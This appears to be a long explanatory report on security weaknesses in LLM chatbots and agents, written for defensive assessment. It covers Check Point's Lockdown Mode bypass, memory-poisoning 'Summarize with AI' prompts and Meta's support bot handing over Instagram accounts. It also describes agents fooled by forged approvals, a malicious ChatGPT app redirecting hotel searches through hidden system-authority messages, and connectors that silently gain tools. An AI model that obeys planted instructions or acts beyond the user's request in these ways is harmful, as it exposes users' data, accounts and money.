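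Check Point then found a way around Lockdown Mode. When ChatGPT writes code for a web page, it can display a preview inside the chat. The preview runs in a sandbox that keeps it away from the user's login data and asks for permission before it contacts the outside world. According to The Hacker News' *Researchers Bypass ChatGPT Lockdown Mode to Exfiltrate Chats Without User Interaction* (2026), ChatGPT blocked direct attempts to open a new window, but the sandbox's underlying permissions still allowed it. Check Point found an indirect way to open one, and the sandbox's restrictions did not apply to it.

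A malicious prompt, a custom GPT or a shared chat could use this to send out the contents of a conversation. In the desktop application, this could happen without the user clicking anything. The attacker also controlled what appeared in the window and could show a fake ChatGPT update that installed malware. OpenAI fixed the flaw on 18 September 2026, and Check Point's findings appeared in early November. TechRadar's *AI security controls are only as strong as the wider application environment* reports that OpenAI added the safeguards on its servers.

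The mistake was in the code that displays web content, so better model training would not have fixed it. The same preview feature had another serious flaw, which the security company Parameter Labs described about a week earlier. According to The Hacker News, an attacker could publish a ChatGPT conversation and send someone the link. If that person opened the preview, the attacker's script ran in their logged-in session and could take over the account, another case of cross-site scripting.

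### Evidence of attacks on real users

In all these cases, researchers attacked their own accounts or test systems. They proved that the flaws existed but did not show that criminals had used them. Varonis looked for signs of real CoSnitch attacks and found none. This is only weak reassurance because, by Varonis' own account, the attack produced no activity that ordinary security tools would detect.

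The clearest evidence involving real users concerns advertising. Microsoft (2026) examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different prompts designed to plant promotional instructions in assistants' memories. They came from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. Many were built into "Summarize with AI" buttons. When a reader clicked one, the prompt told the assistant to summarize the page and to remember the company as a trusted source. Free software for making such buttons was already available, and its promoters described it as a way to become more visible to AI systems.

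All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products. None of the prompts Microsoft describes tried to steal data. But a person who asks an assistant for medical or investment advice presumably doesn't expect the answer to favour a company because of a button they clicked weeks before. Microsoft also points out that a trusted website may have a comment section, and the assistant might treat strangers' comments there as reliable too.

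Microsoft counted attempts but doesn't report how many users' memories changed. The results varied between assistants and over time. Some previously reported methods against Copilot no longer worked when Microsoft tried them.

Surveys of the public web also show more mischief and self-promotion than theft. Khodayari and colleagues used a web archive and two services that scan internet-connected machines to find 15,387 planted instructions. Only 54 templates accounted for 95% of them. The most common template, with 3,504 instances, told AI systems to produce random numbers. About 4,000 instructions were meant to protect a site's content, 3,000 to expose automated visitors and 1,500 to influence a reputation. One website had 1,262 copies of an instruction to send the user to a different site. About 70% of the instructions were in page code that browsers don't display, so human visitors would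 not have noticed them.

Google has also searched the web for known patterns of indirect prompt injection, using Gemini and human reviewers to remove false alarms, according to SecurityWeek. According to daily.dev's summary, most of what Google found was harmless pranks, attempts to influence search results or simple experiments, but it also found attempts to steal data and commands meant to cause damage. Malicious cases rose by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. Without the starting number of cases, that percentage doesn't show how large the problem is.

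The number of planted instructions these surveys find doesn't show how many victims there were, because an instruction does no harm until an assistant reads and obeys it. Theft also requires access to private data and a way to send it out. The surveys also leave out private email, calendar invitations and shared conversations, which many of the most serious demonstrations used to deliver their instructions. An attacker who wanted one company's documents would have little reason to post the instruction on a public page where a survey could find it.

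## What changes when a chatbot can act, or shares a conversation with third-party apps?

When a chatbot can only answer questions, a successful attack produces a false answer or leaks something the chatbot has read. A chatbot that can also pay refunds, reset passwords or book hotels can cause people to lose money or their accounts. This can happen without an attacker. If the model misreads an order and refunds the wrong customer, the damage is the same.

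OWASP's *LLM06:2025 Excessive Agency* (2025) defines excessive agency as a weakness that lets an unexpected, ambiguous or manipulated model output lead to a damaging action, whatever made the model go wrong. The usual causes are too many functions, too many permissions and too much autonomy. OWASP's 2026 list keeps all three, according to SC Media.

Suppose the camping shop lets its assistant handle refunds:

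| Cause | In the shop | A narrower design |
|---|---|---|
| Too many functions | The developer installs a general order-management tool, which can also delete orders | A tool that can only look up and refund orders |
| Too many permissions | The tool logs in with an account that can change every customer's records | Access only to the orders of the customer who is logged in |
| Too much autonomy | The assistant pays any refund it decides on | An employee approves refunds above a set amount |

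Fixing one of these problems can leave the others in place. If the assistant can refund only the logged-in customer's orders, that customer may still persuade it to refund a tent that arrived undamaged.

### Why permission checks belong in the service

The confused deputy problem is older than LLM-based chatbots. The programmer Norm Hardy named it in 1988 after an incident with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to the directory holding the billing records. A user without that permission told the compiler to save output under the billing file's name, and the compiler overwrote the records. The operating system had checked only the compiler's permission, not the user's.

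A chatbot that uses one powerful account for everybody has the same problem as the compiler. The order system receives a request from an account that is allowed to do anything, and nothing in the request shows which customer is asking. Like PortSwigger, OWASP advises checking permissions in the service rather than in the model, and it wants every request checked. Android Developers' *Mitigate excessive agency vulnerabilities*, Google's guidance for app makers, recommends that the service also check the values the model supplies.

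The service can make this check only if it knows whom the chatbot is acting for. Longo, Verna and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Permissions*, describe two ways of handling this in Microsoft 365, Microsoft's office software for organisations. With a *delegated* permission, an app acts for the user who is signed in. If $P_{\text{app}}$ is the set of things the app has permission to do and $P_{\text{user}}$ is the set of things the user may do, the app can do only what is in both sets:

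$$P_{\text{app}} \cap P_{\text{user}}.$$

With an *application* permission, the app acts under its own identity and can do everything in $P_{\text{app}}$ regardless of who is signed in, which may include reading mailboxes across the organisation. If an assistant uses application permissions to answer employees' questions, a trainee might persuade it to fetch the chief executive's email. With delegated permissions, the trainee would get an error message no matter how persuasive the request was.

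Delegated permissions work well when the attacker is the person chatting, but they help much less when an honest user's assistant follows someone else's instructions. In the thefts through connected email, the user had the right to read the email, so the assistant could read it too.

### The Instagram hijackings

In March 2026, Meta announced an AI support assistant to help people with Facebook and Instagram account problems, as Tangermann (2026) reports in *Meta's AI Support Bot Is Giving Hackers Access*. People locked out of an Instagram account could ask it for a password reset link. Attackers found that they could request a reset link for somebody else's account and have it sent to their own email address.

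On a weekend in late May, hackers briefly defaced the Instagram accounts of the Obama White House and the Chief Master Sergeant of the US Space Force with pro-Iranian images, according to Krebs on Security (2026). The hackers also claimed to have taken several short account names, which can sell for large sums.

Most of the victims were less prominent. The Maine Attorney General's *Data Breach Notices* (2026) lists 20,225 people affected. It dates the breach to 17 April and Meta's discovery to 31 May, so the attacks went on undetected for more than six weeks. The total is an upper bound because some of the accounts counted may have been accessed by their real owners, according to Meta's *Incident Notification* (2026), a letter to Nebraska's attorney general. The attackers could reach private messages, contact details and linked accounts, but Meta did not know what, if anything, they had read.

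Meta and the hackers agree that two-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login, protected the people who had turned it on.

The hackers' video shows the assistant adding a new email address to the account on request. A threat researcher quoted by Krebs on Security compared this to tricking a human support worker. Meta, however, said the assistant "functioned as intended" and blamed separate code that failed to check whether the address belonged to the account. Willison thought the case hardly counted as prompt injection, and blamed Meta for connecting a chatbot to a process that let it take over an account in one step.

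Meta's explanation fits how simple the attack was. The attackers didn't need to disguise an instruction or keep prompting the model until it complied, and comparing two email addresses would have stopped them whatever they typed. The explanation is less convincing as a defence of the product, because Meta chose to let the assistant start a password reset without a human involved, and nobody seems to have tested what happened if the address was wrong.

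Account recovery is also unusually difficult to automate. The shop can identify a customer from the login session, but someone who is locked out has no session. The registered email address may be the best evidence of identity available, and some honest users will have lost access to that too. Requiring access to that address would keep them locked out, but allowing exceptions lets an attacker try to argue for one.

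Meta turned off the assistant on the day it discovered the attacks, cancelled the outstanding reset links and made the affected users prove their identity again. *Meta confirms thousands of Instagram accounts were hacked* (Whittaker, 2026) mentions reports that hijackings were still happening that week. Before bringing the assistant back, Meta planned to add the missing check on email addresses and to review similar recovery systems on its other platforms.

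### Customer-service agents that trust an email

Many companies also let AI agents answer their support email, where it can be even harder to know who is asking. Inti De Ceukelaire, a founding member of the security company Intigriti, tested such agents and presented the findings at DEF CON 34, a hacking conference. In a few weekends, the work earned more than $50,000 in bounties, which companies pay for reports of security flaws. *Hacking AI customer service agents* (Ayoub and De Ceukelaire, 2026) describes what went wrong.

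Many chatbots offer to email customers a transcript of the conversation, which includes whatever the user typed, even if that user is an attacker. De Ceukelaire found a chatbot whose transcript feature could be used to send a phishing message to another person from the company's own support address. The usual advice to check the sender wouldn't help the recipient, because the address was genuine.

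Other agents accepted the sender's name on an email as proof of identity. If such an agent could also look up bills or change account details, an attacker could use it on a customer's account and, in some cases, receive the reply. Checking that the email was authentic did not always prevent this, because one part of a system might check one address while another part used a different address to find the account. The attacker could then pass the check with their own address and still receive someone else's data. The service should establish the customer's identity once and pass that result to every later step.

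Extra login codes had similar gaps. One chatbot limited wrong guesses but did not reliably tie the limit to the account. Some companies also ran an automated telephone line with weaker checks, and De Ceukelaire took over an account by guessing the answer to an identity question. Attackers will use the easiest channel, so the limit has to apply to the account across all channels.

Ayoub and De Ceukelaire are also sceptical of human approval, the usual remedy for too much autonomy. An employee and an AI agent can receive different versions of the same email, so the employee may approve a request without seeing the instruction that produced it. An attacker can also write an email that appears to contain an earlier approval from the company. In one of their examples, this led to a refund of $4,200.

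Approval can still be useful if the employee sees the right information. For the camping shop, that means the amount, the order and the account receiving the money, taken directly from the payment system and not from the agent's summary. The shop should also record approvals in its own database, where customers can't enter their own.

The bounties are good evidence that companies considered these flaws real, but they don't show how common the flaws are. Ayoub and De Ceukelaire describe individual cases and don't report how many agents passed the same tests.

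### Apps that share one conversation

In the Instagram case, the person typing was the attacker. When a conversation includes apps from several companies, the attack may come from one of the apps, while the user is authorized to do everything the chatbot does on their behalf.

ChatGPT had an early version of this problem with plugins, which let the model call other companies' services. In 2023, Iqbal, Kohno and Roesner identified ways that users, plugins and the platform could attack one another, and found existing plugins that showed the potential for such attacks (*LLM Platform Security*). OpenAI later withdrew plugins, and in October 2025 it launched ChatGPT Apps, which can do more. An app can supply tools for the model to call, display its own interface in the chat and send messages to the model.

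*Confused ChatGPT* (Wang, Jha and Lin, 2026) reports 122 apps in December 2025, when OpenAI opened its app store, and 888 in early May 2026. After a user connects an app once, the model can call it in any conversation where it seems relevant, even if the user hasn't mentioned it.

All the apps in a conversation share one context, so a user can find a flight with one app and ask another to add the departure to a calendar without copying the details across. But when the model uses one app, it also reads what the others have added to the context, and it cannot reliably distinguish one app's text from another's.

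An app can add text to the conversation by returning a tool result or by using a documented feature that sends the model a follow-up message. A recipe app, for example, might use this feature to have the model suggest substitutes for an ingredient. Wang and colleagues found that a malicious app could use the same feature to leave an instruction that affected how the model used a different app later in the conversation.

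The test used two apps, a malicious one that found tourist attractions and an honest one that searched for hotels. In one version of the attack, a user planning a trip to Tokyo asked for hotels and got hotels in Osaka. In the other, the model immediately called the hotel app, although the user had not asked for a hotel. The model was the confused deputy because it could call the hotel app and the malicious app could not.

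The hotel app could not have prevented either result by checking permissions, because it received a properly formed request for a real city on behalf of a user entitled to make it. The user would probably blame the hotel app or assume ChatGPT had made an ordinary mistake. A confirmation showing the city before booking would give a user who read it a chance to notice.

Both versions worked on all six models that Wang and colleagues tested, from o3 to GPT-5.5 Thinking. GPT-5.2 Thinking needed different wording because it received the app's messages with the authority of a user message instead of a tool result. The researchers held several separate conversations for each model and attack, but they don't report how often each attack succeeded. Their results therefore don't distinguish an attack that always works from one that works once in ten conversations, which would be a much smaller problem.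 None of the models was newer than GPT-5.5, so later ones may behave differently.

OpenAI never reviewed the malicious app, because the researchers kept it in their own accounts. They argue that review would offer limited protection. Many apps assemble their messages while running, often from material on the developer's server, and the developer can change that material after OpenAI approves the app.

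### Two parameters missing from the documentation

The follow-up feature also accepted two parameters missing from OpenAI's public documentation. One gave an app's message the authority of a system message, which ranks above the user's messages. The other kept the message out of the chat window. Together they let an outside company give the model an instruction with that authority without the user seeing it. The effect is similar to that of forged system messages in website plugins, except that here the platform itself assigned the higher authority.

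Wang and colleagues found both parameters in the code that OpenAI sends to every user's browser, and confirmed that the browser passed them on to ChatGPT. In controlled comparisons, the model also treated messages with the higher authority differently. The researchers found no outside developer using either parameter in the 806 app components they analysed, and they suspect that OpenAI created the parameters for its own apps. If so, OpenAI failed to prevent other developers' apps from using them.

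The attacks on the six models did not depend on these parameters, so removing them would not prevent the attacks. On GPT-5.5 Thinking, the researchers also tested other ways for an app to influence the model. Text in a tool's description did influence it. Structured data returned by a tool also reached the model, but it resisted every instruction the researchers placed there, which suggests that training gives some protection on some routes.

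They also name several dangers they did not test, including theft of data from other apps and false entries in ChatGPT's saved memory.

### Isolation and its price

Phones also run programs from many companies side by side. Android gives each app a separate identity and its own protected memory. Apps can exchange messages only through channels controlled by the operating system, which checks the sender's permissions before delivering anything. iPhones confine apps similarly. Wang and colleagues point out that operating systems have separated users and programs since the 1960s, and argue that OpenAI should have built something equivalent before admitting outside developers.

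One proposed defence is to give each app a separate context. The main model would summarise what the user wants, pass the summary to the app's context, and inspect the app's answer before adding it to the main conversation. A malicious app could then no longer write an instruction directly into the text that the model reads when it uses another app.

The comparison with phones fails at the inspection step, because Android can check a message's sender and destination without interpreting its contents, while a language model has to read an answer to judge it. An instruction in the answer can influence the model as it reads. For example, a hotel app's answer might include a remark that the user prefers Osaka, which could be true or an attack. Wang and colleagues accept that their design would reduce the risk without removing it. The ChatGPT flaws reported by Tenable are a practical example.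 OpenAI had given web browsing to a separate model, but hostile instructions still got through in that model's answers.

Isolation would also make apps less useful, though perhaps by less than Wang and colleagues suggest. In their design, a hotel app and a rewards app would both return their answers to the main conversation, where ChatGPT could still compare prices, although they write that isolated contexts would prevent this. Apps are more likely to miss relevant details. If a user mentioned a knee injury an hour ago, the summary sent to the hotel app might leave it out, and the app might suggest a hotel without a lift. Each extra context would also take more computing time, but every app would learn less about the user.

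The researchers suggest some easier steps in the meantime. OpenAI could remove the two undocumented parameters without affecting any documented feature. It could also label every app's message in the chat window and ask the user before text from one app leads to a call to another.

They reject removing the follow-up feature, partly because they say this would break a substantial fraction of apps. By their count, 75 of the 888 apps (8.4%) used it. Their stronger argument is that apps would still have to return results to the model, so a malicious app could still add text to the shared context.

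Wang and colleagues reported the problem to OpenAI on 9 March 2026. By their account, OpenAI acknowledged the report but ruled it outside its bounty programme, which at the time treated prompt injection as a behaviour of the model rather than a flaw in the platform. Both parameters still worked in May.

That ruling makes sense for an instruction that fools a model, but less sense for the parameters, because ordinary code accepts or rejects them and OpenAI could change that code without retraining the model.

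### Connectors that change after approval

An app can change after a user has checked and connected it. PromptArmor's *Claude and ChatGPT Connectors Change Every 9 Minutes* followed 2,517 connectors from mid-May to the end of June and found changes in 37% of them. Permission changes were a small part of what it counted, but a July 2026 headline on SecurityLab.ru, a Russian news site, reported that a third of Claude and ChatGPT connectors had changed their permissions within six weeks.

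| What PromptArmor counted | Number |
|---|---|
| Connectors with any recorded change | 931 |
| New tools on existing connectors | 1,686 |
| Rewritten tool descriptions | 1,127 |
| Tools that changed the inputs they accept | 664 |
| Connectors that began adding instructions to the model's context | 283 |
| New permission scopes requested | 86 |
| Read-only connectors that gained tools able to change data | 21 |

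A permission scope is a named permission, such as the right to read a user's files. Even if every one of the 86 new scopes had belonged to a different connector, they would have affected only

$$\frac{86}{2{,}517} \approx 3.4\%$$

of the connectors. The real share must be smaller, because some connectors added many scopes at once. Brex, a finance service, added 16.

The "every nine minutes" in PromptArmor's title is an average across all the connectors combined, and 63% of them did not change at all. A few changed very often, including those for Datadog, a monitoring service, with 310 changes, and Zscaler, a security company, with 185. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors connectors, so it has an interest in making the changes sound alarming.

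A connector can become more dangerous without asking for a new permission. Microsoft 365, like many other services, uses OAuth, in which an app's access token lists the permissions that somebody has granted. Adding a permission therefore normally requires fresh approval, but adding a tool may not if the connector already has the permission that the tool needs. During the study, Dropbox's connector grew from 8 tools to 24. The number that could change data rose from 3 to 10, and the number that could delete or overwrite something rose from 0 to 4.

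Changes to descriptions also matter because text in a tool's description can influence the model, as Wang and colleagues found. Most of the 1,127 rewrites were probably meant to make a tool work better. PromptArmor gives a more worrying example from the instructions that connectors can now add to ChatGPT's context. One connector's instructions told the model to send feedback to the connector's developer whenever a tool gave poor results, and that feedback might include the sensitive data the user was working with.

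Data may also go further than the user expects. PromptArmor's *2 in 5 Claude Connectors Call External AI* examined all 487 connectors then in Claude's directory and found that 189 appeared to send requests to a second AI service. A company that had approved Anthropic as a supplier could therefore be sharing data with an AI provider it had never assessed.

PromptArmor counted 1,014 connectors in ChatGPT's catalogue in early May, while Wang and colleagues counted 888 apps on 4 May. They may have included different kinds of listing. Both describe very fast growth, and PromptArmor's count reached 1,933 by the end of June.

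Excessive permissions were already common in ordinary business software. Longo and colleagues collected more than 8,000 add-ons for Microsoft 365 but could find both a description and a list of permissions for only 1,069. Part of the gap may be due to the difficulty of collecting the data, because their program could install only 432 apps automatically. But they also found that Microsoft's own stores were inconsistent. Users could install the same Wikipedia app from three places, only one of which listed any of its permissions.

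The researchers grouped the apps by purpose and looked for permissions that differed from those of similar apps. Many apps requested access across a whole organisation, such as reading and changing its entire staff directory, without an obvious need. An unusual request does not prove bad intent, and some apps requested fewer permissions than their stated purpose required. Still, an administrator who connects a chatbot to such an app may give the model access that nobody properly examined when only people used the app.

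PromptArmor notes that Claude lets administrators enable or remove whole connectors and set permissions for individual tools. An organisation could use these settings to allow Dropbox searches but block deletions, although someone would have to notice when a new tool for deleting files appeared.

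## How are these weaknesses classified?

Suppose a company approves a connector, which later gains a tool for deleting files. The chatbot now has what OWASP calls excessive agency. This is also a supply-chain problem, because the change came from an outside supplier, and a programmer might record it as a missing permission check. All three descriptions are correct, but they suggest different remedies.

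The main classification schemes differ in what they sort:

| Scheme | What it sorts | How the camping shop could use it |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Risks to an application | To decide what to deal with first |
| NIST's adversarial machine learning taxonomy | Attacks, by the attacker's goal, knowledge and access | To work out who might attack and what they would need |
| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques that attackers use | To reconstruct an attack and find places to detect it |
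| CWE | Flaws in software | To find the mistake in the code |
| Survey taxonomies | Stages or layers of a system | To find which part failed and who runs it |

The current taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published in 2025, distinguishes four goals of attackers who target generative models: disrupting the service, corrupting its output, extracting private information, and getting the model to do something its makers forbid. It also considers what attackers know about the model and what they control. The stranger who posts the groundsheet review and the customer who argues for a half-price tent both want to corrupt the shop assistant's output, but the stranger needs only permission to post a review.

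MITRE, a non-profit that does research for the US government, maintains both ATLAS and the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE). ATLAS describes what attackers do, based on real incidents and researchers' demonstrations, and groups techniques by purpose, such as collecting data or sending it out. CWE describes mistakes in software and gives each a number. SQL injection is CWE-89 and cross-site scripting is CWE-79. MITRE added an entry for prompt injection, CWE-1427, when it extended the list to language models. The divisions in one scheme rarely match those in another. *LLM Threat Coverage Atlas*, a comparison by mr-akuma, groups two ATLAS techniques, one for prompt injection and one for disguising the prompt, with OWASP's single entry for prompt injection.

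Surveys of the research often sort weaknesses by stage of a chatbot's development and use. Hashemi Natanzi and Tang use eight stages: data collection, pretraining, later training to align the model's behaviour, packaging and supply chain, retrieval and memory, prompting, tool use, and deployment and maintenance. They argue that the name of an attack is not specific enough. "Poisoning", for example, can mean tampering with training data, a document store, a tool description or an assistant's memory. The camping shop can clean its own document store, but it can't change the data its provider used for training.

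*LLM in the Middle* (Moia, Sanz and colleagues, 2025) reviews 198 works on attacks or defences, selected from 2,217 search results. It sorts threats by stage, severity and type of use, and treats a plain chatbot separately from one that retrieves documents or acts as an agent. This helps developers rule out threats that don't apply to their system. For example, a shop whose chatbot has no tools can skip the threats that depend on them.

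### OWASP's list since 2023

OWASP's list has no legal force, but auditors and corporate buyers treat OWASP's material as a minimum standard, according to *OWASP LLM Top 10* (2026), a guide from Respan, which sells tools for testing AI applications. OWASP (2026) published the third edition of the list in August.

| 2026 rank and risk | 2025 rank | 2023 rank | Change of scope in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
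| 1. Prompt injection | 1 | 1 | Adds instructions hidden in images or audio, and instructions that persist in memory |
| 2. Sensitive information disclosure | 2 | 6 | Covers leaks through timing, token probabilities and caches |
| 3. Excessive agency | 6 | 8 | Refers to a separate OWASP list for agents |
| 4. Supply chain | 3 | 5 | Adds model files that are not what they claim to be |
| 5. Data and model poisoning | 4 | 3, as training data poisoning | Adds extra training that removes a model's safeguards |
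| 6. Unbounded consumption | 10 | 4, as model denial of service | Emphasises requests that cost the attacker little and the victim a lot |
| 7. Misinformation | 9 | 9, as overreliance | Adds wrong output that leads to wrong actions |
| 8. Hidden context exposure | 7, as system prompt leakage | None | Adds tool descriptions and other hidden text |
| 9. Vector and embedding weaknesses | 8 | None | None |
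| 10. Improper output handling | 5 | 2, as insecure output handling | Adds command-line windows, automatically loaded links and insecure code written by assistants |

Embeddings are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text, and many retrieval systems compare them to find relevant passages. SC Media points out that when several customers share such a system, one may be able to infer something about another's documents even if everyone has to log in.

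Two entries from 2023 have disappeared. OWASP merged model theft into unbounded consumption and divided insecure plugin design between excessive agency and supply chain.

OWASP's identifiers follow the ranking, so they change meaning between editions. LLM06 was sensitive information disclosure in 2023, excessive agency in 2025 and unbounded consumption in 2026. A test report that mentions LLM06 without a year could refer to any of the three.

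Unbounded consumption rose four places on the OWASP list and excessive agency rose three, although *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), by the security-testing software company Invicti, describes excessive agency's rise as the biggest. Improper output handling fell the furthest, although its scope grew. A security engineer quoted by ReversingLabs, a software-security company, attributes such a fall to other risks becoming more urgent. Flaws in this bottom-ranked category can still be severe. Of the 41 flaws that Ma and colleagues found to be exploitable only through a model, most involved unsafe use of the model's output, and about half were critical.

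The categories also overlap. In *Thoughts on the 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs release*, rharang argued that OWASP could divide vector and embedding weaknesses among prompt injection, excessive agency and supply chain. In a study by Shifat and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled 100 randomly chosen security advisories using OWASP's 2025 categories, and 37 advisories needed more than one label. Supply chain was the most common label, applied to 44 advisories, partly because every advisory in the sample concerned a software package that other developers might build on.

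To distinguish agents more clearly from other LLM applications, OWASP has had a separate Top 10 for them since December 2025. It applies to models that can use tools, keep memories and affect other systems. The list for LLM applications covers models built into a larger program. A shop's chatbot that answers questions and pays refunds falls under both, and OWASP recommends reading the two lists together.

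### Votes and incident records

Until 2026, OWASP based its ranking entirely on practitioners' judgement. For the new edition, it also gathered 7,714 records from public vulnerability databases and a database of harm caused by AI. Automated classifiers assigned a category to the 6,639 records (86%) that had enough detail, and OWASP used these to compare the risks.

An entry in a vulnerability database usually records a reported flaw, whether or not an attacker ever used it. People often describe both figures as counts of "real incidents", which could therefore mislead.

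The vote made up three-quarters of the result and the records one-quarter. OWASP's project leaders told ReversingLabs that they didn't want one noisy year of data to override the judgement of hundreds of practitioners. They thought a quarter was enough to change a risk's position when the vote and the data differed widely.

The practitioners' vote and the records gave sensitive information disclosure similar rankings, and both supported a higher place for excessive agency. They differed most on prompt injection and misinformation. Practitioners ranked prompt injection first, but it would have dropped out of the top ten on the records alone. Misinformation ranked near the bottom in the vote but near the top in the records.

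OWASP can't have simply averaged the two sets of ranks. Prompt injection was first in the vote and eleventh at best in the records, so its average would have been at least

$$0.75 \times 1 + 0.25 \times 11 = 3.5.$$

Sensitive information disclosure would have averaged about 2 and taken first place. The size of prompt injection's lead in the vote probably counted too.

Infosecurity Magazine reports that OWASP attributes the small number of records to developers working hard to prevent prompt injection, so that fewer successful attacks reach public databases. This is plausible, but the count can't confirm it, since there would also be few records if attackers seldom exploited the risk. Invicti goes further than the evidence allows when it takes the low count to mean that the defences are working.

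Reporting practices may also keep the number down. Providers often fix a hosted chatbot on their own servers, and a flaw that users can't patch may never get an entry in a vulnerability database. OpenAI excluded the attack between ChatGPT apps from its bounty programme because it treated prompt injection as a behaviour of the model.

The number of labels each record gets also matters. Shifat and colleagues found prompt injection in 18 of their 100 advisories, making it the third most common category. They also found improper output handling, excessive agency or both in 13 of those 18. Someone who gave each advisory only one label might have put most of the 18 under one of those consequences instead of prompt injection. If OWASP's classifiers did something similar, that could explain part of the gap.

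The same comparison helps explain why misinformation ranks high in the records. Shifat and colleagues found no security advisories about it, because advisories describe software flaws and a chatbot can give a wrong answer without one. Its high count therefore probably comes largely from the AI-harm database. Whether misinformation belongs on a security list depends on whether the list should include damage without an attacker. OWASP has good reason to include it now that chatbots can take actions, because a refund to the wrong customer costs the shop the same amount whether it results from an attack or a model error.

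### Prompt injection and classic injection

In SQL injection, command injection and cross-site scripting, a program treats text as a command when it should treat it as data. Prompt injection fits the same description. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, September 2026), a comparison with web security, describes prompt injection as an advanced form of attacks in which untrusted web content manipulates a system. The paper places it alongside the older injection flaws in a group called "instruction injection and confused-deputy attacks".

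Others think the resemblance obscures the most important difference, which is that prompt injection is harder to prevent. Steve Wilson, who founded the OWASP list, told ReversingLabs that prompt injection at first seemed comparable to SQL injection, which careful programmers can largely avoid, but he now thinks that assumption was wrong. In the same article, Jason Soroko of the security company Sectigo gives the same reason as David C, that models have no equivalent of a parameterised query. Each defence makes an attack less likely to succeed, but none reduces the chance to zero.

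A programmer can read the code for the camping shop's order lookup and confirm that the database will never run a customer's input as a command. But the code that puts a customer's review into the context can't show that the model will never follow instructions in the review, so the shop can only test the chatbot and measure how often an attack works.

The analogy is also limited because classic injection needs a command, while a review that falsely claims the tent leaks can mislead the model without one. Respan describes attacks on retrieval that exploit how the system measures similarity and may also contain no instructions. Even a perfect way of separating instructions from data would not stop these attacks.

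Shifat and colleagues found that LLM software contains no new kind of coding error. This is good evidence about the code around the model, where the classic flaws and remedies still apply, but it is little evidence about the model itself, or for the view that prompt injection is an old problem. The advisories they studied concern software packages and take their labels from CWE's existing list, so a new weakness in how models process text would be hard to see in them.

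Singh and colleagues matched nine of the ten risks on OWASP's 2025 list with flaws in CWE, mainly by comparing how they work. They found no direct equivalent for misinformation, which they attribute to the way models generate text and not to a classic software flaw. Shifat and colleagues counted which CWE labels appeared with each risk in their 100 advisories. The results differ:

| OWASP risk | Closest classic flaws, according to Singh and colleagues | Most frequent flaw in Shifat and colleagues' sample |
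|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | Injection of code, commands, SQL or scripts | Command injection (5 advisories) |
| Excessive agency | Missing authorization or authentication | Command injection (8) |
| Supply chain | Use of outside code without adequate checks | Operating-system command injection (9) |
| Data and model poisoning | Missing checks that data is authentic | Unsafe deserialization (4) |
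| Unbounded consumption | Uncontrolled use of resources | Missing limits on resources (5) |
| Misinformation | None | No advisories |

The match is close for unbounded consumption. A shop that already limits how many requests a visitor can send to its website understands most of the problem, though it also has to limit the cost of each request. The match is also close for missing permission checks, which led to the Instagram hijackings and the exposed order lookup.

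For excessive agency, the two columns describe different parts of the same failure. Missing authorization let the model take an action it should not have been able to take, and command injection is the coding error that made the action dangerous. The counts are small, so they are better used as examples than as estimates of how common each combination is.

CWE categories can also be too broad. Singh and colleagues match both sensitive information disclosure and system prompt leakage with CWE-200, exposure of sensitive information, so readers can't tell from that number alone whether a chatbot revealed a customer's address or its own instructions.

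### One ChatGPT flaw under each scheme

The attack that used an internal package service to pass Gmail data from one ChatGPT account to another is a useful test of the classification schemes, because it required both a manipulated model and a failure to keep accounts separate. The classifications below are based on the schemes' definitions, and some are debatable.

| Scheme | Classification | What it brings out | What it hides |
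|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP 2026 | Prompt injection leading to sensitive information disclosure, with excessive agency as a contributing cause | The model followed an attacker and had access to private email | The service shared between accounts |
| NIST | Indirect prompt injection, with the goal of extracting private information | The attacker needed no inside knowledge of the model, only a way to get text into the victim's session | The component that failed |
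| MITRE ATLAS | Prompt injection, then collection of data, then exfiltration | The order of events, and the points where someone might have detected them | Why a route between the accounts existed |
| CWE | Poor isolation between accounts, or a missing authorization check | The mistake that OpenAI could correct | The model's part in reading the email |
| Hashemi Natanzi and Tang's stages | Prompting, tool use and deployment | The attack crossed several parts of the system | The exact coding error |

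The attacker used the software package service only to pass messages between accounts. OffSeq's *The Shared Clipboard Inside the Sandbox* (2026) describes this as a covert channel that the service created unintentionally, which fits CWE's categories better than OWASP's. OWASP's supply-chain category is a poor fit because the attacker didn't tamper with any software.

NIST's distinction between direct and indirect attacks is also less clear here than it appears in the table, because the same attack could begin as direct and continue as indirect. If the victim pasted in a prompt the attacker had written, the first instruction arrived as an ordinary user message. Later tasks arrived through the package service, which makes them indirect.

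ATLAS is the most useful scheme for detecting a similar attack. The victim saw a normal answer, and the only clue was a label beside it, according to medianet's *Sicherheitslücke in ChatGPT entdeckt* (2026). ChatGPT recorded the label only after it had read the email. Setting out the steps in order shows an investigator that this warning came too late to prevent the access.

Moia and colleagues come closest to identifying the underlying design problem, because their scheme lists shared infrastructure among the design choices that affect a system's security. A reviewer using it would have a reason to ask what else the supposedly isolated containers shared.

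The label can also affect whether investigators connect one case with another. According to medianet, Check Point traced both this flaw and a later compromise of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, to the same internal service. Someone who filed the ChatGPT case only under prompt injection could easily miss that link. They might also recommend more training for the model, which would have left the channel between accounts open.

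## How can a particular chatbot be assessed?

Suppose the camping shop hires a tester to find out whether its assistant is safe to keep running. OWASP's categories suggest which kinds of problems to look for, but the tester has to find out which of them this shop has. Before testing, the tester needs the owner's written permission. It has to cover more than the website, because a test message may also reach the model's provider, a payment service or another company's calendar, each of which may have its own testing rules.

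### Inventory and code review

The tester starts by listing every input, data store and tool, along with each tool's permissions. Moia and colleagues argue that the interfaces, databases and processing code around a model belong in a security assessment too. They want design choices recorded, including where prompts and data come from, which resources the model can reach and which software libraries the system depends on.

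The tester records who can change each entry, including people whose access should have ended, such as a former web designer.

The tester then follows each input that a stranger controls through the code, to see whether it can reach a tool or another customer's data. Piskozub and colleagues argued that this kind of review finds flaws that attacks from outside miss, and for a chatbot some of the most important facts are invisible from the chat window:

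| Question | What the chat window reveals | Where the answer is |
|---|---|---|
| Which message role does retrieved text get? | At best, a guess based on the answers | The code that builds the context |
| Does the order lookup check who is asking? | Whether a few attempts failed | The lookup's code and its database account |
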